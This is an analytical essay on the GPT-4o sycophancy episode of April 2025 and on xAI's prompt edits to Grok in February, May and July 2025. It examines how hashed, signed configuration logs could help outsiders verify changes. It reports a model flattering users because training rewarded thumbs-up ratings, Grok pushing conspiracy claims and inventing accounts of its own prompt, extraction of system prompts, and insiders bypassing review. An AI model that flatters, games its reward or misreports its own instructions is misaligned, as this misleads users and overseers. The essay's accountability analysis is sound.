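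Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal was too easy to exploit. In the usual method, raters choose the better of two answers, whereas ChatGPT users who click a thumb rate one answer on its own. Lambert also quoted the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they click these buttons.

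The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that several may have contributed in combination. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

OpenAI tested the update before release, and nearly all the results were good. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, did not track sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and a handful reached this stage. Staff came to call the winner HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred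 HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

A good result in the A/B test was much weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks, which its A/B tests also measure, so flattery could raise both the model's reward in training and its score in the test.

The people whose job was to talk to the model were less impressed. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly "off" but were more concerned about tone and style, and that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to the newspaper's sources, the warning was clearer. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, recalled that HH seemed too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and three employees described a Slack channel the team had set up to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good numbers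 more weight than a few people's misgivings, and has since called this the wrong decision.

### How much OpenAI announced

OpenAI gave some public notice of the update. On 25 April, Neowin (2025) reported a post in which Altman announced that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and improved "both intelligence and personality". The entry for that day in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds, intended to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

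So users learned of the change a day after it began, and were told little about it. Neither text mentioned the new reward signal or the testers' doubts. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* called the upgrade "mysterious" and asked what OpenAI had improved and why. "More proactive" may have been a favorable description of the eagerness that bothered the Model Behavior team, but readers of the note could not have guessed that.

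OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. The claim that it had not announced the update is odd given Altman's post, unless OpenAI does not count a single line from its chief executive as an announcement. The release notes clearly did contain too little information, but OpenAI may not have had a much better description to give. In August 2024 it had admitted that it did not yet know how to measure and communicate such changes in detail.

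OpenAI publicized Sunday night's prompt edit less than the update itself and did not list it in the release notes. Users learned of the edit on Monday from an employee's personal account, and they saw the wording only because somebody extracted the prompt.

### The leaked prompts

The employee was Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the company had rolled out a first fix the night before. He said it had originally launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" but had found an antidote. "System message" means the system prompt, so readers took this for an official diagnosis.

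Willison asked whether anybody had captured the prompt before and after the fix, and Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, had (Willison, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, 2025). Pliny's file, *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), is timestamped 14:52 New York time on 28 April, perhaps half a day after OpenAI made the edit.

OpenAI replaced the prompt's instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe" with one to engage warmly yet honestly and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". It made some unrelated edits at the same time. The new prompt told the model to ask at most one follow-up question and, if a user accepted its offer of a picture, to normally search for one instead of generating it.

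Comparing the old and new prompts seemed to explain the sycophancy. The old prompt asked the model to imitate the user, the new one forbade flattery, and McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had blamed the prompt. Willison introduced the old wording as part of the prompt "that caused the sycophancy". OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, could have corrected this, but it mentioned neither McLaughlin's remark nor the leaked line. It blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which pointed towards training. On 30 April, Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, wrote that "in the absence of a denial" he had decided to believe that removing the line was part of the fix.

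Journalists repeated the story with different degrees of confidence. In the Fortune article *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman reported that Pliny had found changes that could have caused the flattery, but added that the problem probably went deeper. In *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT*, Stokel-Walker wrote without qualification that the leaked prompt had set ChatGPT on its misguided course.

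Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once a company has fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and prompting alone will not easily remove it (The Decoder, updated 29 April). Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. According to VentureBeat (2025), she attributed the flattery to shifts in training and called system prompts too blunt a tool for behaviour as delicate as disagreeing gracefully.

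OpenAI's full explanation of 2 May described the prompt edit as a quick way to reduce the harm while the company prepared to restore the old weights. That day Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, told his readers that the edit had been a temporary fix. He also corrected the earlier post, saying that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that other observers had seen it in the prompt for much longer. Two days later Lambert stated that OpenAI had released new weights, not just changed the prompt.

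McLaughlin's mistaken account was still being repeated after OpenAI corrected it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), dated 30 July and written by four former US government technologists, quotes OpenAI's full explanation at length. It also lists McLaughlin's remark as evidence of how the model became sycophantic, without noting that the two accounts conflict.

The two explanations may conflict less than they appear to. An instruction that was fairly harmless with the old weights could have made the model flatter users more with the new ones. In that case, the prompt did have "unintended behavior effects", even though it was the weights that had changed. OpenAI has not published any measurement that separates the prompt's effect from that of the weights.

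### The log, day by day

OpenAI served all four combinations of two sets of weights and two prompts in less than a week. The table shows them with invented hashes, on the assumption that the prompt did not change on 24 April. This fits OpenAI's account, but the company has never stated it.

| From | Weights | System prompt | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | b3d0 | 2c77 | nearly everyone |
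| 24 April | f19a | 2c77 | some users, then everyone by 25 April |
| Late on 27 April | f19a | 90e4 | everyone |
| 28 April | b3d0 | 90e4 | some users, then everyone by the end of 29 April |

On Thursday 24 April, a log would have shown new weights about a day before Altman's post and the release note. Nobody would have known what to do with this short head start, because the log would have shown only that the weights' identifier had changed from b3d0 to f19a. A reader would have had no reason to suspect flattery rather than, say, worse arithmetic.

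The first row is limited to "nearly everyone" because some users had already been talking to HH, and others to the rejected candidates, in the A/B test before the rollout began. A log of every configuration served to anyone would therefore have listed f19a earlier, among a handful of other new hashes. OpenAI has not said when the test took place, so how much earlier is unknown. Such a log would be more complete but harder to read, since most of the new hashes would soon disappear. It would need to record who received each version, as in Ojewale and colleagues' scheme.

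That record would also have been useful during the rollout and the rollback, when two versions were live at once. Altman announced on 29 April that free users had the old model back and that paying users would get it later in the day. For some hours, paying users still had the sycophantic version, so two people could send ChatGPT the same question and get answers from different weights. Anyone who compared screenshots that day without knowing this could easily have concluded that the rollback had failed or that the model was erratic.

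A log would have helped on Monday 28 April, when McLaughlin blamed the system message, because readers could have checked the order of events. New weights had arrived on Thursday, complaints had surged from Friday, and the prompt had changed only on Sunday night. The log would have shown no prompt change on or just before 24 April, so the old prompt could not have been what was new, whatever it contributed. Outsiders did not learn this until 2 May. With a log, they could have known it four days earlier and, more importantly, before the wrong explanation spread.

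If OpenAI did change the prompt on 24 April, a hash-only log would have been less decisive, because it would have shown two changes on the same day and no way to choose between them. A readable log would have let people search for the line about the user's vibe and see when it first appeared. Another of Pliny's files, elder-plinius (2025), offers some evidence of what they would have found. It gives the 16 April prompt of o3 and o4-mini, two other OpenAI models, which contains almost the same line. Hashes could not have revealed this resemblance, because they match only when whole files are identical, and the prompts differ elsewhere.

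A readable log would have covered more than the two moments captured in the leak, though it would hardly have been faster than Pliny. A before-and-after comparison shows what OpenAI removed on Sunday night but not how long the text had been there, so people guessed.

A configuration log would also have been more reliable than extracting the prompt from the chatbot. *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025) records how one user extracted GPT-4o's prompt on 6 May. The first requests produced generic answers, a later one produced made-up instructions, and the next produced a shortened version of the real text. The full prompt appeared only after a further request. With a published hash, the user could have checked which text was genuine. But the prompt contains the current date, so if OpenAI hashed the finished text, the log would show a new prompt every day. OpenAI would have to hash the template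 instead, and the user would have to replace the date with its placeholder before comparing.

A reader who saw only the log's entry for 27 April could have wrongly concluded that the fault lay in the prompt. A company can edit the prompt to suppress a fault in the weights, which is much quicker than replacing the model. OpenAI did this again in 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT*, reinforcement learning had taught its models to mention goblins and other creatures too often, and OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 not to. A log entry for that edit could have misled a reader in the same way.

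### Which version came back

OpenAI announced that it had restored "an earlier version" of GPT-4o, and later called it the previous version. It did not name the version, and outsiders disagree about which it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a model released in late March 2025 and known internally as GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the version as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot from November 2024.

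The newspaper is probably right. Its reporters spoke to employees, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in January and March 2025, so the November snapshot was not the previous version. When the March model came out, developers could use it only under the undated name chatgpt-4o-latest, and the article may have used an older dated name because there was no newer one. But this is an inference from circumstantial evidence, even though hundreds of millions of people were using the model. With a hash-only log, anyone could have compared the hash of the model restored on 28 April with the hashes for March and November.

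The faulty version had a similar naming problem. It was HH inside OpenAI and gpt-4o-2025-04-25 in the DeepLearning.AI article. Lambert, who wished OpenAI would give it an official identifier, called it "GPT-4o-new". Ordinary users could identify versions only by date. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one user recalls that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and not sycophantic. The user could have meant either the model of early April or the one that returned at the end of the month.

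The log would have been most useful in this episode for proving the rollback. Georgetown Law pointed out three months later that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone to verify them. If the hash b3d0 had been in the log since March and reappeared on 28 April, that would have shown that OpenAI had recorded the same weights, bit for bit. Abraham and Bucknall note that Replicate's hashes already allow this kind of check.

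The restored model's hash would have matched an old log entry only if the log had started before the update and OpenAI had restored exactly the same file. Even a copy stored at a different numerical precision would have a new hash. Only an enforced log would have tied the entry to the model running on the servers, although even an unenforced one would have been more precise than "an earlier version".

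The log would also have shown that the rollback restored the old weights (b3d0 in the table) but not the old prompt (2c77). The prompt extracted on 6 May still contained the instruction to engage "warmly yet honestly". Keeping the new prompt was presumably sensible, since it included an instruction not to flatter. But users did not get back the ChatGPT they had on 23 April, and nobody could test the effect of restoring the weights by comparing answers from before and after.

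### What the hashes would have left out

The restored version, b3d0, was also sycophantic, though a reader who saw it return in the log could reasonably have concluded that the sycophancy was over. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* reported complaints of excessive flattery after the update of 27 March, and Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates covered that version too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI went back no further than GG because it did not want to lose the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. The log could have proved that OpenAI restored the earlier model as promised, but it would not have shown whether that model was good for its users.

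This matters because the restored model was in use for much longer than HH, the version that made the news, which answered most users for about four days. ChatGPT kept agreeing too readily with some people through the spring and summer, and the newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Its reporters do not assign each case to a version. A log could have helped them do so for conversations with known dates, but it could not have shown that the version caused the crisis.

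The timing of complaints is not a reliable guide either. Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, recalls that complaints grew for about ten days and then rose steeply after the update. OpenAI's notes list no new version of GPT-4o between 27 March and 25 April. If a configuration log had also shown no new version, it would have ruled out new weights as the cause of the mid-April complaints. People might have been noticing the March model's behavior, repeating what others had noticed, or reacting to a change elsewhere in the configuration.

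ChatGPT's harness can add memories (facts from a user's earlier conversations) to the model's input. OpenAI found that this made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. A log could record a new version of the code that handles memories, but not the memories themselves, which are private and differ between users. Two people could therefore get different amounts of flattery from the same logged configuration.

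Attaching test results to each hash would have made matters worse on 24 April. The entry for f19a would have shown good scores, because OpenAI's tests had gone well and none of them tracked sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had instructed its models in published guidelines not to be sycophantic, but OpenAI added such a test to its release process only after the rollback.

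Users revealed the behaviour by describing their conversations, and some of this evidence was available long before April 2025. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, using software to sort them into themes and track how often each theme came up from day to day. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and using it for mental health support began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Reddit users are not typical of the public, and a rise in such posts does not by itself show that a model flatters people. But a method that used only the posts available at the time would have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, six months before OpenAI released HH.

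## Unauthorized edits to Grok's system prompt, February and May 2025

OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 to try to suppress a fault in the weights. At xAI, the problem was the edits to Grok's system prompt, first in February 2025 and again in May. Both times the company said someone had made the change without permission. Such changes are harder to record in a configuration log than ordinary updates, because a company can't write an entry for a change it doesn't know about.

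### The February instruction

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February, and users soon found that it criticised its owner. By 22 February, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), it had called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation. It had also put President Donald Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. xAI stopped the death penalty answers by adding an instruction to the prompt, and said that a permanent fix would follow.

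That weekend users discovered another instruction, which xAI had not announced. It told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump and Musk* (2025) reports that some users turned on the "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning, and asked who spread the most misinformation. The reasoning referred to an instruction not to mention either man. According to eWeek, another user asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when choosing sources for this question, and the resulting list included the instruction. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the screenshots that spread on X to a user known as Wyatt Walls, who posted the line on Sunday 23 February.

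Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed the edit on X the same day. He said that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone, believing it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", that Musk had not been involved, and that xAI had reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out. TechCrunch had reproduced the behaviour once, but by Sunday morning Grok was mentioning Trump again, which is consistent with at least his account of the reversal.

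Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, gave xAI credit for admitting the edit and undoing it quickly, but thought the company's excuse made matters worse because it meant xAI let new staff push a system prompt on their own. The Decoder, however, reported that the review process missed the change before a larger update went live, which would mean that xAI did have a review.

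### The missing date

Outsiders therefore had the text and an explanation within about a day of noticing the instruction, but they never learned when it was added. Neither Babuschkin's posts nor the press reports gave a date, and xAI does not appear to have published one since. The instruction could have been in use for a few hours or for most of the six days since the launch. Babuschkin's statement that it was "immediately reverted" refers only to the time after users complained.

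Grok's answers could not establish the date of the edit, because the instruction didn't work reliably and Grok could name Musk even while it was in place. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a Business Insider report on an answer that called Musk a "notable contender" for biggest spreader of disinformation, even though the displayed reasoning included the instruction to ignore sources that said he spread it.

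Users dated another line, apparently the one about the death penalty, by comparing extracted prompts. According to Mowshowitz, it was in the prompt on 21 February but not on the 20th. The misinformation line was probably harder to catch because it was in the part of the prompt that returns search results, according to Walls's post, which Latin Times (2025) reproduces. Someone who extracted Grok's main prompt in a conversation without a search might never have seen it. A log that covered only the main prompt would not have included it either, so the log would need a hash for every piece of text that the harness adds to the input.

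A reader with such a log, even one that recorded only hashes, could have used the extracted text to date the instruction. Suppose the log showed that the search prompt's hash was 3e91 at launch, c05d from some later day, and 3e91 again from 23 February (the hashes are invented). The reader hashes the full extracted text and gets c05d, so that version contained the instruction. The reader then deletes the instruction, hashes what remains, and gets 3e91, which proves that the edit added only the instruction. The log entry for c05d gives the time of the edit.

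If the line came with a larger update, as in The Decoder's account, the second hash would match nothing. The reader would know when the version with the line began, but would have needed a readable log to tell whether the previous version had it too.

What the public knows about this episode comes largely from posts on X, which their authors can delete. In one of them Babuschkin wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected, so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. By July, Willison noted, Babuschkin had deleted it, though a screenshot survived. (The prompt itself told Grok not to reveal its instructions. Babuschkin said this was only to stop the model from reciting them unasked.)

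The reversal did not bring back the old answers for good. In April, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 now declined to name a biggest spreader of misinformation, even when the question was rephrased. xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control, and when somebody called for openness about those as well, Babuschkin answered "Good point" (*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). A hash-only log would have shown whether the prompt had stayed the same, as xAI said, and whether the weights or the search code had changed.

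### The edit of 14 May

Grok also has an account on X that replies publicly when users tag it. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, the account began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory Musk had often drawn attention to, into unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then discussed attacks on white farmers. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* mentions a similar reply to a video of a kitten playing in a sink. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok would apologise and then bring up South Africa again.

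New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behaviour, on the same day. It stopped within a few hours, and somebody deleted many of the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

xAI released its statement on Thursday evening, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints it in full. It said that an "unauthorized modification" to the response bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the edit had circumvented xAI's code review for prompt changes. The statement did not name the person who made the edit or include the edited text, and xAI does not appear to have released either since. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*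 adds that xAI did not explain how an unauthorized person had such extensive access or why the edit at first went unnoticed.

Some reports date xAI's statement to 15 May and others to 16 May. Both are right, depending on the reader's time zone. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* shows xAI's post with the later date. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) is timestamped 4:50 UTC on 16 May, which was 9:50 pm on 15 May in California.

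The time of the edit is uncertain by an hour because xAI gave it in PST, Pacific Standard Time, while California uses daylight time in May. If xAI meant the local time at its offices, the edit took effect at 10:15 UTC. If it meant PST literally, the edit took effect at 11:15 UTC. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* used the first reading and calculated that it was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar, where Musk was about to land. On the second reading, it was 2:15 p.m. there. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof of Musk's involvement, and neither time provides any. But people were using the time to speculate about who had made the edit, and a log entry in UTC would have removed the ambiguity.

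xAI gave no time at all for the reversal. This matters because on Thursday 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the same edit, which had reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives". If xAI had restored the old prompt everywhere on Wednesday, the edit could not have been in the input that produced an answer on Thursday, and there would have been another cause to look for. An honest log entry for the restoration would have shown whether The Decoder's theory was possible.

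A log entry for the edit would have identified the prompt as the source more than a day and a half before xAI did. Many people guessed correctly before xAI's explanation. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot very quickly, with no regard for the rest of its behaviour, would edit the system prompt. But there are other ways to make a chatbot fixate on a subject. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying the parts of the model that represent the bridge, with no instruction to do so in the prompt. A log with separate hashes for the prompt and the weights would have shown whether the instructions or the model had changed.

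### Grok's explanations of itself

Before xAI commented, people asked Grok what had happened and got contradictory answers. Some replies stated that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real, according to a Guardian report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*. A reply to CNBC stated that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. After xAI's statement, Grok's output attributed the change to "some rogue employee". CNN's report, also in the database, opens by attributing the words "rogue employee" to xAI, but xAI's statement does not contain them.

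None of these answers is evidence, because a model keeps no record of who edited its prompt or when. It can copy text from its input, as Grok did in February, but it can also make text up. Grok can search X, where users were already discussing its behaviour. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reported that Grok cited users' posts and news reports as proof that somebody had tampered with it.

Grok's most detailed answer went to Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and New York Times columnist, and included what it presented as its "verbatim" prompt. The text contained an instruction to accept the narrative of white genocide as real and acknowledge the complexity of the issue when responding to queries. This fits the replies quite well, since the supposed instruction was not limited to questions about South Africa and many replies described the claim as complex or highly debated. But a model with access to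 reports of its own strange replies could easily have generated a prompt to fit them.

In February, Babuschkin confirmed that the extracted line was genuine. In May, xAI neither confirmed nor denied Tufekci's text. A published hash could have confirmed it if Grok had copied the prompt exactly. A mismatch would have proved little, since even a missing comma would have produced a different hash.

### What xAI promised

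In its statement of 15 May, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. According to the TechCrunch report *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company would also publish a changelog there. xAI promised additional checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a team to monitor around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

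The first promise amounts to a readable log of prompts, provided the servers run the published text. When heise read the prompts on GitHub, it found mostly technical instructions. It found no trace of the edit because xAI had restored the earlier prompt before publishing anything. DiResta, who had been drafting a call for visible, versioned prompts when the announcement came, worried that the publication might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. xAI kept publishing the prompts but copied them over by hand, and Willison found that by July the public set was incomplete.

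The monitoring team would see a problem only once it appeared in Grok's answers, so it could shorten an episode but not prevent one. DiResta also wanted audit trails for outputs, which a configuration log does not provide. Such a trail would have preserved the replies that somebody deleted on 14 May.

The promise of stricter review most directly addresses what went wrong, because xAI already had a review process in May and someone got around it. Whether new checks would hold depends on whether the servers enforce them or xAI relies on employees to follow them.

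### An insider who skips the log

Suppose xAI had kept a voluntary log in May, with entries written by its review tool. Once a colleague approved an engineer's edit, the tool would publish an entry and send the new prompt to the servers. Whoever avoided the review on 14 May would also have avoided the log, which would have shown no change to the prompt that day. Until xAI's statement, the log would have been worse than no log, because a reader who trusted it would have looked for the fault in the weights or the search results.

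xAI could reduce this risk without enforcement. A separate program could read the prompt from the live servers every minute and log its hash, and the insider would then have to interfere with two systems. But the program would only record the edit, and Grok would go on posting.

With an enforced log, each server would hold a list of the keys allowed to sign prompt changes. Before loading a new prompt, the server would compute its hash, find the matching log entry, and check both the signature and the proof that the entry is in the log. If anything was missing, it would keep the old prompt. An insider with access to the stored text would therefore also need a signing key to put an edit live, and the log would record the time, the hash and which key was used.

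A signing key does not identify the person who used it. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that an xAI employee had exposed an API key on GitHub. The security company GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. It gave access to xAI's models but, as far as anyone has reported, not to Grok's prompt. If a signing key had been as badly protected, the log could have pointed to an innocent employee.

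A public log could label the signing keys "key 1" and "key 2" without naming their holders. Outsiders could still see whether the key that signed a bad edit had also signed routine ones, or whether the same key had signed the February and May edits. Leaving out names would also spare employees the kind of public attention given to the one who made the February edit. Babuschkin did not name the person but publicly described them as a former OpenAI employee, which Javi Soto, an OpenAI engineer, called "next-level toxic behavior".

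If the insider did have a valid key, a readable log would have helped most. At 3:15 a.m. in California it was 12:15 p.m. in Berlin, and anyone there who followed the log could have read the new instruction within minutes, probably before Grok had posted most of its replies. This would have worked only if someone was watching and entries were published quickly. With a day's delay, the entry might have appeared after the replies had stopped.

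Prompt edits like these are much better suited to a log than new weights are, because a reader needs no technical training to see what is wrong with an order to ignore sources critical of the company's owner. The prospect of exposure might also deter an insider, although it did not in February, when users could already extract Grok's prompts. But Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler and more relevant to the conversation, and a reader could easily overlook a mild instruction about which sources to prefer.

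### Two signatures on every entry

xAI could also have required signatures from two different keys on each entry. The servers would then refuse an edit signed by one person, so a lone insider would need an accomplice, a stolen second key, or control over the servers' own check.

Two signatures would also let outsiders test the word "unauthorized", which in May rested on xAI's statement alone. Gizmodo observed that the statement did not say outright that an employee had made the edit. If xAI had published its approval rule and its list of keys in advance, the log would have allowed these conclusions:

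| What the log shows | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|
| Two valid signatures | The edit met xAI's own rule. To call it unauthorized, xAI would have to say that somebody had misused a key or broken another policy. |
| One valid signature | The edit broke the rule. If the servers ran it anyway, the enforcement failed. |
| No entry | Somebody went around the log, or the prompt was not the cause. |

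The same record could have shown which account of February was right. If the employee asked nobody, the servers would have rejected the edit because it lacked a second signature. If reviewers overlooked the line in a larger update, the entry would have carried both signatures, and the two-signature rule would not have blocked the instruction.

Signatures can't show whether the second person read the text or why anyone signed. Mowshowitz suspected that the February employee was trying to anticipate what xAI's leadership wanted, and two colleagues who made the same guess could both approve the edit in good faith. Outsiders also can't tell whether one person holds both keys. xAI could give one key to an outside auditor, but the auditor could then delay every change to the prompt.

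Even without an auditor, requiring a second signature can delay an urgent fix when a chatbot is misbehaving in public, especially overnight. xAI could require one signature to restore a prompt already in the log and two for any new text. One engineer could then have undone the 14 May edit, because xAI fixed it by restoring the previous version. The death penalty instruction of February was new text, so it would have had to wait for a second signature.

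## Grok in July 2025: published prompts and unpublished code

After the South Africa incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files along with a history of every edit. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler on X. Journalists blamed a suspicious new line in the published prompts, but xAI blamed other instructions, at least one of which had never appeared in the GitHub repository.

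### What the repository contained

The GitHub repository grok-prompts began in mid-May with a single commit, or saved set of edits. A commenter on isaacfrond's Hacker News link, *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, complained about the missing history and pointed out that a public repository is no guarantee of what its owner runs on the servers that answer users.

GitHub protects fairly well against tampering. Each commit contains the hash of the one before it, as in Ojewale and colleagues' chain. By autumn, xAI's GitHub page also showed 358 copies in other people's accounts, so xAI could hardly have rewritten an old prompt unnoticed. But the date on a commit comes from the computer that made it, and xAI's staff copied the prompts over by hand.

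The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, lists five kinds of prompt in the repository in November 2025: those for Grok 4, Grok 3, the Grok bot on X and a feature called Grok Explain, and the text that xAI places before developers' own prompts in the API.

These files are templates, and the prompt the model receives depends on which settings are on. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese blog post, reproduces the May files. Grok 3's template adds the line about searching the web and X unless a setting called disable_search is on, and adds the lines about remembering earlier conversations only if enable_memory is on. Two such settings can produce four prompts from one file, and ten could produce 1,024. The file doesn't show which settings were on for a particular user.

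Researchers can easily mistake one version of the prompt text for the prompt that users get. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias, used a Grok 4 prompt "as deployed by xAI" as its neutral baseline. The printed text introduces Grok's additional tools but lists none, probably because the conditional lines had dropped out, yet it later includes instructions for handling search results. Users who had search switched on presumably got a longer prompt.

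### Two timelines

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added several lines to the published prompts, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025). In one, xAI told Grok that it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them well. In another, xAI told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The Verge's report came out on Monday, before Grok posted its worst replies, and cautioned that xAI might have made other changes out of public view.

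On Tuesday 8 July, the Grok account on X named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", linked Jewish surnames to extreme left-wing activism and embraced the name "MechaHitler", as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

xAI gave its explanation late on Friday night, 11 July in the United States and already 12 July in Europe. It posted the statement from Grok's own account, so *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) had to tell readers that the posts appeared to come from the company and not from the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated some code upstream of the bot, which unexpectedly put a set of deprecated (retired) instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the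 bot.

| Eastern time | In the repository | In production, by xAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 6 July, 7:01 pm | The "politically incorrect" line appears | xAI gives no information |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 2 am | No sign of a change | New upstream code brings back retired instructions |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 6 pm | The line is still there | xAI disables the bot |
| Later on Tuesday | The line disappears | The bot's replies remain off |

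If the servers received the "politically incorrect" line when the repository did, Grok ran with it for 31 hours before the upstream update. Czopek dates the praise of Hitler to Tuesday, after the update, which fits xAI's account. But the repository shows only when somebody published the line, and the servers could have been using it since Musk's announcement on Friday. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, dates the change to Monday in Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025).

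xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad replies stop. Willison (2025) reproduced the result. One line told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The remaining one told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

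### The line everyone could read

By the time xAI published these findings, the press had largely attributed the replies to the line in the repository. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) connected them to Sunday's update. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reported that NBC News had found "clues" in the published prompts. Czopek wrote that the antisemitic comments "followed" the new instructions, and quoted Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who said that making Grok more "politically incorrect" would bring a flood of such posts.

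xAI then removed the line late on Tuesday, which looked like an admission. But it was changing other things that evening too. The bot's replies were off, and the Grok account said that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). With so many changes at once, the end of the antisemitic replies could not show which of them had mattered.

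In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison compared xAI's explanation with the repository and found that the line about offending people who are politically correct appeared nowhere in the repository's history. Anyone who had read every published version of the prompt would have missed an instruction that xAI considered a main cause of the problem.

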